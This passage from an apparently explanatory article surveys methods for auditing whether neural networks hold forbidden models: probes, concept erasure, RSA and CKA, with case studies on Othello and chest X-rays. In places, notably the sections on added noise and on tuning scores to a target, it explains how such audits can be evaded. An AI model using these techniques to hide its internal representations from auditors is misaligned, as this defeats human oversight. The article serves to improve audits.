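| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then *m* × *t*. If a layer holds *m* and *t* in separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not their product, because no weighted sum separates the two black cases (*m* and *t* both +1 or both −1) from the two white ones. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. A linear probe for colour would also have worked if its inputs had been limited to positions with Black to move, because colour then equals *m*.

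The network also uses this representation. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Late in the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board could be decoded from. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for nearly full boards.

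Later work has largely confirmed that linear probes can decode the board state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they can do so even in a single-layer Othello network. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and one kind of rule violation from another.

If a rule had forbidden this network to model the board, an auditor who tried only linear probes for black and white would have reported little sign of a violation, even though a linear probe with different labels could read a nearly perfect board model. Better baselines would have made the mistake worse. Garg calculated that a classifier that uses only who placed each disc, ignoring later flips, labels 80 percent of squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe reached only 74 percent in Garg's tests,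 so by this standard it gave no evidence of a board model. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe recovered 92 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. Comparing a probe with a baseline helps an auditor avoid giving a network too much credit, but it doesn't show whether the auditor chose the wrong variable.

A network can also look more competent than it is when a probe can decode the board from it. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes decoded the board from an Othello network trained on championship games with an error rate as low as 9.4 percent. But Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network, also trained on championship games, would predict a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones,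 it produced mostly invalid games.

### Race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging is the best-studied case in which a protected attribute is present but there is no clear proof that it is used. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The networks achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on images from other hospitals. Obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, from disease labels at most 0.61, and from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and in most cases they did nearly as well with one-ninth of an image as with the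 whole.

Gichoya and colleagues suggested that medical networks "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that lead to unequal outcomes. Their experiments did not establish this, because a network trained to recognise race may work differently from one trained to recognise disease.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) froze networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer on each to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. They did the same for a network trained only on white patients, one trained on everyday photographs, and one with random weights.

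| Network under the probe | AUROC, white | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe predicted race as well from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from the disease network. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the disease network learned anything about race from its training to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease network used race, though statistical tests linked its output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to whether patients were Black.

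Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, present evidence that disease networks use the demographic information they encode. They trained thousands of networks with varying settings and found that the better a probe could predict a demographic attribute from a network, the larger that network's gaps in error rates between groups tended to be. For race and pleural effusion, the correlation was 0.71. Training methods designed to stop networks from relying on group membership narrowed the gaps with little loss in performance. This is better evidence of use than a probe score, but it is still indirect, because the correlation could have a common cause and retraining changes much else in a network.

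*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the part of general-purpose image networks' activations that an attribute linearly predicts, then trained new linear disease classifiers on what was left. Linear probes predicted race (Black or white) from the original activations with an average AUROC of 0.83, yet removing race lowered disease AUROC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered disease AUROC by 0.018, twelve times as much. Removing race narrowed the average gap in disease AUROC between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

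These results need not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who trained whole networks to detect disease and compared error rates at a fixed decision threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports no significant racial difference in AUROC in any of 299 models, but significant differences in false-positive rates in 259 of them at one hospital and 140 at another. If a network adds the same amount to every score in one group, that group's false-positive rate rises, but its AUROC stays the same because the ranking within the group doesn't change. Unequal false-positive rates don't prove that a network uses race. Glocker and colleagues found that some such differences largely disappeared once they balanced the test patients for age and disease.

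### What erasure removes and what it leaves

Kim and colleagues' subtraction is a form of concept erasure, which edits activations so that a probe can no longer recover a chosen concept. Erasure serves both as a remedy and as a test of whether the network uses the concept.

*LEACE* (2023) gives exact formulas for linear erasure. If the label of each input is available and there are two groups, the edit is simple:

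new activations = old activations − mean of the input's own group + mean of all inputs.

Both groups then have the same mean, and the covariance between the activations and the label is zero. Another version of the method needs labels only when fitting the edit and can then process unlabelled inputs. After the edit, no linear probe trained with a standard convex loss (a measure of error with no false minima for a linear probe) can do better than one that ignores the activations. Researchers call this property linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it holds on the data used to fit the edit but may not hold on new data.

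Linear guardedness is much weaker than independence. Suppose that an activation *x* is always 0 for one group and is −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. Both means are 0, so linear erasure changes nothing, but squaring *x* always reveals the group. The same problem arises with the Othello board. If *m* and *t* are independent and each is −1 or +1 equally often, their product, which gives the disc's colour, has zero covariance with both. An auditor who linearly erased the colour from a layer holding only *m* and *t* would therefore leave the layer unchanged, yet could correctly certify that no linear probe can find the colour.

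Later layers can recover such information without a special mechanism. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a linear classifier with more than two classes can leak an erased concept completely through its predictions. In the example above, a classifier could assign three classes the scores *x*, −*x* and 1/2. The third class scores highest when *x* is 0, and one of the other two does when *x* is −1 or +1, so the predicted class reveals the group. The last layer of a language model is such a classifier, with thousands of tokens as its classes.

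This also happens with real data. After Kim and colleagues linearly removed race and sex from the X-ray activations, a nonlinear probe still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. Linear probes had scored lower before the removal, at 0.83 and 0.94. The small effect of removing race therefore shows only that the linear disease classifiers made little use of the linearly encoded information about race. When Kim and colleagues applied a nonlinear erasure method to five attributes, erasing race and sex again had the smallest effects, though these were not zero.

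An average over all inputs can also hide a linear signal within a subgroup. If an activation is higher for Black patients among the sick and lower among the healthy, the two differences can cancel in the average, and global erasure will then leave both in place. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore describes fitting separate linear probes within each task class, as well as a nonlinear probe, after erasure.

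Some newer methods aim to defeat nonlinear probes as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost with it. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods as offering only limited guarantees of complete erasure, so one probe may fail after such an edit even though a different probe would succeed.

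## Representational similarity analysis: comparing patterns of distance

A probe tests only for the variable the auditor has labelled, which is why probes for black and white discs missed a board model built on "mine" and "yours". Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no labels. The auditor takes a reference network known to model the prohibited domain and checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in it also produce similar activations in the audited network.

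Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to test computational models against measurements of brain activity, but had no general way to match a model's units with recorded neurons or with the small volumes of tissue in a brain scan. Comparisons between people, or between species, had the same problem. They therefore compared the relations between inputs instead of the activity patterns themselves. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019), which applies RSA to language models, traces the idea to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970. Laakso and Cottrell used a similar method in 2000 to compare neural networks with different numbers of units.

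### From activations to a score

The auditor chooses *N* audit inputs, runs both networks on them, and records the activations at one layer of each. Let *h*ᵢ be the audited network's activations on input *i*, and *h*ᵢₖ the activation of unit *k*. The auditor then computes a distance for every pair of inputs. One common choice is the squared Euclidean distance,

*d*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (*h*ᵢₖ − *h*ⱼₖ)².

Another is the correlation distance, 1 − *r*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ), where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of activations across units. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand inputs give 499,500 distances. Doing the same for the reference network gives a second table, *d*′ᵢⱼ. The result of the analysis is the correlation between the two tables:

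RSA score = corr(*d*ᵢⱼ, *d*′ᵢⱼ) over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

Pearson correlation at this step measures how close the relationship between the two sets of distances is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the inventors of RSA used correlation distance to compute the distances in each table and Spearman correlation to compare the tables.

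RSA doesn't require matching units between layers, because each entry in a distance table belongs to a pair of inputs. The two tables have the same rows and columns even if one layer has 4,000 units and the other has 50. Reordering the units changes no distances. Rotating the activations changes no Euclidean distances, so a rotation cannot hide a forbidden model from RSA that uses Euclidean distance. Rotation can change correlation distances, because they depend on each pattern's average across units, which rotation can change. Other invertible changes can alter both kinds of distance. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit's activation and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters its distance table.

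An auditor without a reference network can use a hypothesis instead. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a model by comparing the distance table it predicts with a measured one. For the chess network, the predicted table might contain 0 for two positions if the king is in check in both or neither, and 1 if it is in check in only one.

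### RSA on the toy network

The toy network's hidden units hold *c* · *a* and the forbidden *f*, and the reference network's only hidden unit holds *f*. The four inputs make six pairs, with these squared Euclidean distances:

| Inputs compared, as (*a*, *f*) | Toy network | At *c* = 1 | At *c* = 3 | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
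| (+1, +1) and (−1, +1) | 4*c*² | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 4*c*² | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) | 4*c*² + 4 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) | 4*c*² + 4 | 8 | 40 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the toy network's column and the reference column is

(2 − *c*²) / (2√(*c*⁴ − *c*² + 1)).

The score is almost exactly 1 at *c* = 0.1, 0.50 at *c* = 1 and −0.41 at *c* = 3, and it approaches −0.5 as *c* grows. The unit that holds *f* fully determines the output in every case, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the score of −0.41 that the network had no model of *f*.

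The minus sign comes from the tiny audit set, in which two different inputs that agree on *f* must disagree on *a*. In a large set with the four combinations equally common, the score approaches 1/√(1 + *c*⁴), which is 0.71 at *c* = 1 and 0.11 at *c* = 3. The score falls steeply because squaring the differences gives the stronger unit even more weight. At *c* = 3, *f* accounts for 10 percent of the variance in the activations but only about 1 percent of the variance in the distances. The score also depends on the type of correlation used. On the four inputs, Spearman correlation gives 0.87 for every *c* below 1 and 0 for every *c* above 1.

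If *a* were the prohibited variable instead, the reference network would encode *a*, and the score at *c* = 3 would be 0.99, even though *a* has no effect on the output. RSA can therefore give a near-perfect score to an irrelevant variable and a negative score to the one that determines the output.

### Strong but irrelevant features

Trained networks have the same problem. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to output two features of the list. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four others (whether their sum was odd or even). The networks learned to output both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer just before the output.

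This imbalance can hide the hard feature from an inspector. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with little trace of parity. When they kept only those two directions in one network, it still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four directions to improve. The network did use the weak parity signal, because shifting the activations along the parity direction reversed the parity answers and left the easy answers unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large.

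Complexity was only one cause of the imbalance. Training a network on parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A feature present in 10 percent of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. The bias also does not always favour the easiest feature. Some image networks represented colour most strongly, while others, which had connections that bypass layers, represented shape most strongly even though they learned it last.

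To test how this affects RSA, Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of several pairs of features and compared them using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed parities looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features, although ideally networks trained on the same pair of features would look most alike. Cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the activations, gave similar results.

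Part of the reason may be that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which isn't true of a feature that only copies a single input. For example, a network can check whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true by testing for "either, but not both", or by testing for "*X* without *Y*" and "*Y* without *X*". Each method leaves different intermediate values in the activations.

This bias complicates audits that look for models of humans. A reader's beliefs are complicated and probably help predict only a small share of a language model's training text. Topic and style are simpler and affect nearly every sentence. If they largely determine the distances, a low RSA score is only weak evidence that the network has no model of the reader's beliefs.

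### Confounded audit inputs

RSA can also produce false alarms. Suppose *a* equaled *f* in every audit input for the toy network. A network whose only hidden unit held *a* would then have the same distance table as the reference network and score 1, even though it contained no information about *f* beyond that coincidence.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They first demonstrated it with two simple systems. In one, the similarity of two inputs depended on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The 100 inputs formed two clusters, centred on the points (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are far apart and lie in very different directions, so the two systems had highly correlated tables.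 The researchers then moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8) without changing either system. These centres are exactly as far apart as before but lie in the same direction, and the correlation was low.

In a second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images in each. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered copies classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was absent, whereas the pixel had no effect on the ordinary network. They therefore relied on entirely different features from the ordinary network.

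The researchers had arranged some of the pixels so that the distances between their ten positions correlated above 0.90 with the distances between the ten categories in the ordinary network. On test images that contained these pixels, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Scores were much lower when the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. On test images without the pixels, all the scores were low.

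The effect also appeared in the third experiment, which compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys viewed 3,200 images in eight categories during the recordings. The added cue was a white five-by-five-pixel patch. When the patches were suitably placed, networks that relied on the patch alone matched the monkeys' distance table about as well as networks trained on natural images. The supplement to an earlier version of the work, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two (*p* = 0.38).

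The fourth experiment placed the pixels without using any brain data, to test whether the earlier result depended on copying the monkeys' distances into the images. It used 910 images in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the distance table of human cortex as well as networks trained on natural images did, again with no significant difference (*p* = 0.65). Pixels at random positions produced a significantly worse match.

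This last result makes accidental confounds more plausible, because many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. A network that uses only texture could therefore produce a similar pattern of distances to one that uses only shape. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have shown that such a confound explains any published finding, and they note that finding the responsible features in natural images would be difficult.

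The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a version of this objection in the 1990s, in a debate over how to compare two people's concepts. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog would have the same position in both people's conceptual spaces, but the positions would mean different things. Some philosophers would reply that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. That doesn't much help an auditor whose rule concerns a particular subject, such as race, because the auditor needs to know what the distances represent.

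### What the corrections repair

Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that estimating activity patterns from noisy brain scans can introduce false structure into the similarity table, and they developed a statistical method that reduces it. Noise correction matters less for artificial networks because an auditor can usually read their activations exactly, leaving little measurement noise to remove. Outliers and small samples can still distort a score, and exact measurement does not remove a confound in the inputs.

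Another correction adjusts for how similar the inputs themselves are. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in networks with random weights, so two random networks can look alike despite computing quite different functions. After adjustment, a score closely related to RSA was only 0.43 for two random image networks, much lower than for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. But the adjustment can remove only the similarity that the auditor's measure of the inputs captures. A single pixel hardly changes the overall difference between two photographs, so subtracting that difference would probably leave most of the pixel's effect.

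The adjustment also doesn't help in general when two networks do the same job with different distances. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four ReLU units whose inputs are directions on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four by an angle φ loses no information, because the next layer can compensate exactly. Yet the dot product of the activations for two inputs a quarter-turn apart is sin φ · cos φ, which varies from 0 to 1/2 as the units turn.

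The same thing happened in 1,000 networks that learned to reproduce rotated images of a handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between two test images correlated with the angle at which the units had settled (0.76), but the networks' errors did not (0.03). Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate this effect. Adding units with equally broad responses shrinks the effect, but training can align or silence units until only four distinct ones remain. Other researchers have shown more generally that networks can compute the same function with different patterns of distance.

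Feature domination has a more direct remedy, which is to give each unit a weight and choose the weights that best fit the reference table:

*d*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ (*h*ᵢₖ − *h*ⱼₖ)².

In the toy network, weighting the first unit 0 and the second 1 raises the score to 1 for every value of *c*. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) used this general kind of reweighting to compare nine image networks with brain scans. However, reweighting makes RSA behave like a probe. If the toy network's output copied *a* and ignored *f*, the same weights would still give a score of 1, so the score would show that *f* is present but not that the network uses it.

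Flexible fitting also makes it harder to tell networks apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations that tested whether an evaluation with flexible fitting could identify which of several models had generated a set of judgements about groups of three items. It identified the right model less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of judgements. An auditor who reweights the units should therefore fit the weights on some inputs, test them on others, and run the same procedure on reference networks known to lack the domain.

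Choosing better inputs can fix both failures if the auditor knows which features cause them. If every input to the toy network has the same value of *a*, only *f* can affect the distances, and the score is 1 for every *c*. Including all four combinations of *a* and *f* equally often removes the correlation that would let *a* stand in for *f*. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets and running controlled experiments on suspected confounds. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that researchers must alter the images themselves to remove confounds.

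Chess allows this kind of control. An auditor can remove a pawn that shields the king from a rook and compare the result with removing a pawn elsewhere. Both changes remove one pawn, but only the first puts the king in check. Such pairs are much harder to build for a reader's beliefs, because a passage that would change those beliefs usually also differs from its counterpart in wording and subject.

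## Centered kernel alignment: a single similarity score and what distorts it

An auditor who uses RSA must choose a measure of distance and a type of correlation, and on the toy network the choice of correlation changed the score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) replaces these choices with a standard formula. Like RSA, it compares two tables of relations between inputs, but its tables contain inner products instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, and it is now one of the most common measures for that purpose.

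### From inner products to a score

The auditor runs both networks on the same *N* audit inputs and records one layer of each. The next step is centering, which means subtracting from each activation that unit's average over the audit inputs. Let *h*ᵢₖ be the centered activation of unit *k* on input *i*. The inner product of inputs *i* and *j* is

*K*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *h*ᵢₖ *h*ⱼₖ.

It is positive if the two inputs tend to push the same units away from their averages in the same direction, and negative if they push them in opposite directions. The reference network gives a second table, *K*′. A function that scores how alike two inputs are is called a kernel, and CKA with this particular kernel is called linear CKA:

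CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ *K*′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *K*′ᵢⱼ²).

If each table is written out as one long list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. It cannot be negative, because the numerator also equals a sum of squares:

Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ *K*′ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ *h*ᵢₖ *h*′ᵢₗ)².

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side adds up the squared covariance of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other.

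Rotating a layer's activations or reordering its units leaves all inner products unchanged, so neither affects CKA. Nor does multiplying the whole layer by a constant, because the denominator cancels it. Other linear maps can change the score. Suppose one network's two units hold *c* · *a* and *f*, and another's hold *a* and *c* · *f*. Both networks carry both attributes perfectly, and a later layer could convert one version into the other by multiplying each unit by a constant. Their CKA is 2*c*²/(*c*⁴ + 1), which is only 0.22 at *c* = 3. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that an exact linear match between two representations does not guarantee a high CKA, and notes that duplicating a feature shifts the score just as rescaling it does.

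### Why CKA displaced earlier measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds weighted sums of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer's activations doesn't change the result. That seems to be what an auditor wants, since the next layer can undo any such map.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose activation patterns are linearly independent. An auditor with 4,000 units and 1,000 inputs would learn nothing from such a measure. They also argued that scale is informative, because networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most. A measure that ignores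 rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual units must ignore every invertible linear map, because every such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling along each axis and another rotation or reflection. CKA must therefore respond when an engineer rescales one ReLU unit and adjusts the next layer to compensate.

Kornblith and colleagues' main evidence was a layer-matching test. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random weights, then checked whether each layer's most similar counterpart in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent for CCA and its variants. On transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well, and one form of CCA was among the best. The test also scores measures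 on how well they recognise the same layer in networks trained for the same task, which is a different problem from detecting a model of one subject among everything else a layer represents.

CKA did better on the image networks because it gives more weight to directions with more variance, whereas CCA weights all directions equally. CKA's weighting is a drawback in the toy network, where CCA would score 1 against the reference network for every value of *c*. However, CCA would also score 1 if the output ignored *f*.

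### How CKA relates to RSA

The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs follows from their inner products:

*d*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ.

To center a table of distances, we subtract from each distance the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. This removes the terms *K*ᵢᵢ and *K*ⱼⱼ and leaves −2*K*ᵢⱼ. The factor of −2 cancels in the formula for CKA, so linear CKA is the cosine between two centered distance tables. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) credits this equivalence to work by Williams in 2024. Ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation subtracts only one overall average and leaves out each input's comparison with itself. These differences and the choice of correlation matter in practice. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports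 only a moderate correlation between results from linear CKA and RSA with Spearman correlation.

### CKA on the toy network

The toy network's hidden units hold *c* · *a* and *f*, and both already average zero over the four inputs. Its inner products are *c*²*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ, and those of the reference network are *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up all 16 entries gives 16, because the terms that contain *a* cancel. The squares of the entries add up to 16(*c*⁴ + 1) for the toy network and 16 for the reference network, so

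CKA = 1/√(*c*⁴ + 1).

CKA is almost exactly 1 at *c* = 0.1, 0.71 at *c* = 1 and 0.11 at *c* = 3, even though *f* determines the output in every case. RSA approaches the same values in a large, balanced audit set, and the strong but irrelevant feature lowers both scores for the same reason.

CKA can also give a false alarm. Suppose a network has a single unit that holds a permitted attribute *b*, whose correlation with *f* is 0.9 on the audit inputs. If both attributes are −1 or +1 equally often, they agree on 95 percent of the inputs. With one unit in each layer, CKA is the squared correlation, 0.81. This network scores higher than the toy network at *c* = 1, so any threshold that flags the toy network also flags this one.

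CKA gives a score of 0.81 whether the correlation between *b* and *f* comes only from the auditor's selection of inputs or also exists among the people the network judges. In the first case, the score is a false alarm, and choosing inputs on which *b* and *f* are independent brings it down to 0. In the second case, if *b* and *f* agree 95 percent of the time among those people, the unit has an association of 0.55 with *f* by Datta and colleagues' measure, and the network may be engaging in proxy use.

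### One displaced input

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens to CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a set of activations and an identical copy, divide the inputs into two groups, and shift one group in the copy by the same amount in a single direction. As the shift grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

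[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [|*m*|² / average |*h*|²] × √*D*.

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, *m* is that group's average activation pattern before the shift, and |*h*|² is the squared length of an input's pattern. *D* is an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively vary in. If the smaller group is one typical input out of 10,000 and *D* is 9, the limit is about 0.0003, so two representations that match exactly on 9,999 inputs can score almost zero.

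This happens because the distant input's inner product with itself grows with the square of the shift. As the shift grows, the table comes to contain little besides the contrast between that input and all the others. The shift need not affect the network's output, since the next layer can give zero weight to the direction of the shift.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer on 10,000 images, then shifted a subset of those activations in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and altered activations soon fell to about 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with more than 90 percent accuracy. Shifting the activations for one image also lowered the score, but they had to move much further. *The Geometry of Meaning in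 Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats this kind of test and again finds that CKA falls, while the paper's own similarity measure stays steady.

A different kernel can help. The RBF kernel scores similarity by a bell-shaped function of distance, and a narrow one compares each input mainly with its close neighbours. In an artificial example from Davari and colleagues, shifting one of two clusters of points quickly pushed linear CKA below 0.2 but did not change CKA with a narrow RBF kernel. However, the narrow kernel was less reliable in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, where it matched 80.6 percent of layers correctly, compared with 99.3 percent for linear CKA.

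### Irrelevant activity

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified another way to lower the score. They wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity to it. They realised that a network could reduce a penalty on CKA by filling some directions with meaningless activity while keeping the reference solution intact in the others.

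They calculate in an appendix how far CKA could fall. If the reference network's activations vary in only *k* directions, and the audited network contains an exact rotated copy of them alongside strong random noise in many further directions, CKA is at most about √(*k*/*N*), where *N* is the number of inputs. With 10 shared directions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is 0.1. This is a calculation and not a training result, but it shows that added noise could hide a complete copy of a forbidden model from CKA without changing the copy.

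The calculation also suggests that a better test is to predict the reference network's activations from the audited network's by linear regression. The prediction remains perfect however strong the noise is, because the regression can give the noisy directions a weight of zero. Prediction in the other direction fails because the reference network contains no information about the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network's activations predict the reference's. An auditor needs to check the regression on fresh inputs, because a layer with more units than inputs can fit almost anything. Like a probe, the test can show only that the information is present.

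### Too few inputs

Small audit sets inflate CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a table of random numbers, with 1,024 rows (inputs) and 1,024 columns (units), with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. The score rose with the number of columns, even though the tables had nothing in common.

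The inflation comes from each input's comparison with itself. That inner product is always positive, and in a wide layer of random activations it is much larger than the inner products between different inputs. Both tables then have large values along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. For two unrelated layers with *p* random units each, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite reduces to

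CKA ≈ *p* / (*p* + *N* + 1).

Two unrelated layers of 4,000 units would score 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations usually vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be large enough to mislead. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling only slightly lowered the CKA scores for one type of scan and left those for another unchanged.

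### Scores tuned to a target

CKA is also a poor safeguard against a developer who knows about the test. Davari and colleagues took a trained image network with 85.9 percent accuracy and trained it further to preserve its outputs while making the CKA scores between its own layers match a chosen pattern. They could make all the layers look alike, with an accuracy of 85.5 percent, or as different as possible, with 85.4 percent. They also produced grids of scores that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin while keeping accuracy above 85 percent. In the network whose layers they had made look alike, training had moved the representations of some images of a single class far from the rest. This is the kind of shift their formula describes, although the training goals did not specify it.

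These experiments tuned the similarity between layers of one network. They did not test hiding a network's resemblance to a reference network, though a developer could add the similarity score between the two networks to the same training objective. Keeping the audit inputs secret might not prevent this, because when Davari and colleagues tuned scores on training images, the changes persisted on separate test images.

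Davari and colleagues did not recommend abandoning CKA, since some of the problematic shifts may be rare in ordinary use. They advised particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from the internet. An auditor will often be in that position.

### Correcting for chance

Debiased CKA removes each input's comparison with itself and adjusts the remaining terms, so that scores, which range from −1 to 1, average close to 0 for unrelated layers. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, it gave about 0 for random and shuffled data. With the real pairings, it showed a small positive similarity for one type of brain scan and none for the other.

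Debiasing doesn't help with strong irrelevant features. On the toy network's four inputs, debiased CKA equals the RSA score computed with Pearson correlation, including the negative score at *c* = 3. On a large balanced set of inputs, it approaches ordinary CKA.

Debiased scores also depend on which activations the auditor records. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used debiased CKA to compare a language model's activations on 1,024 captions with an image model's activations on the matching pictures. The score was 0.184 when they averaged the language model's activations over the prompt tokens, and 0.410 when they averaged over the tokens it generated when asked to imagine the scene. They warn that averaging is itself a confounder, even for unrelated data.

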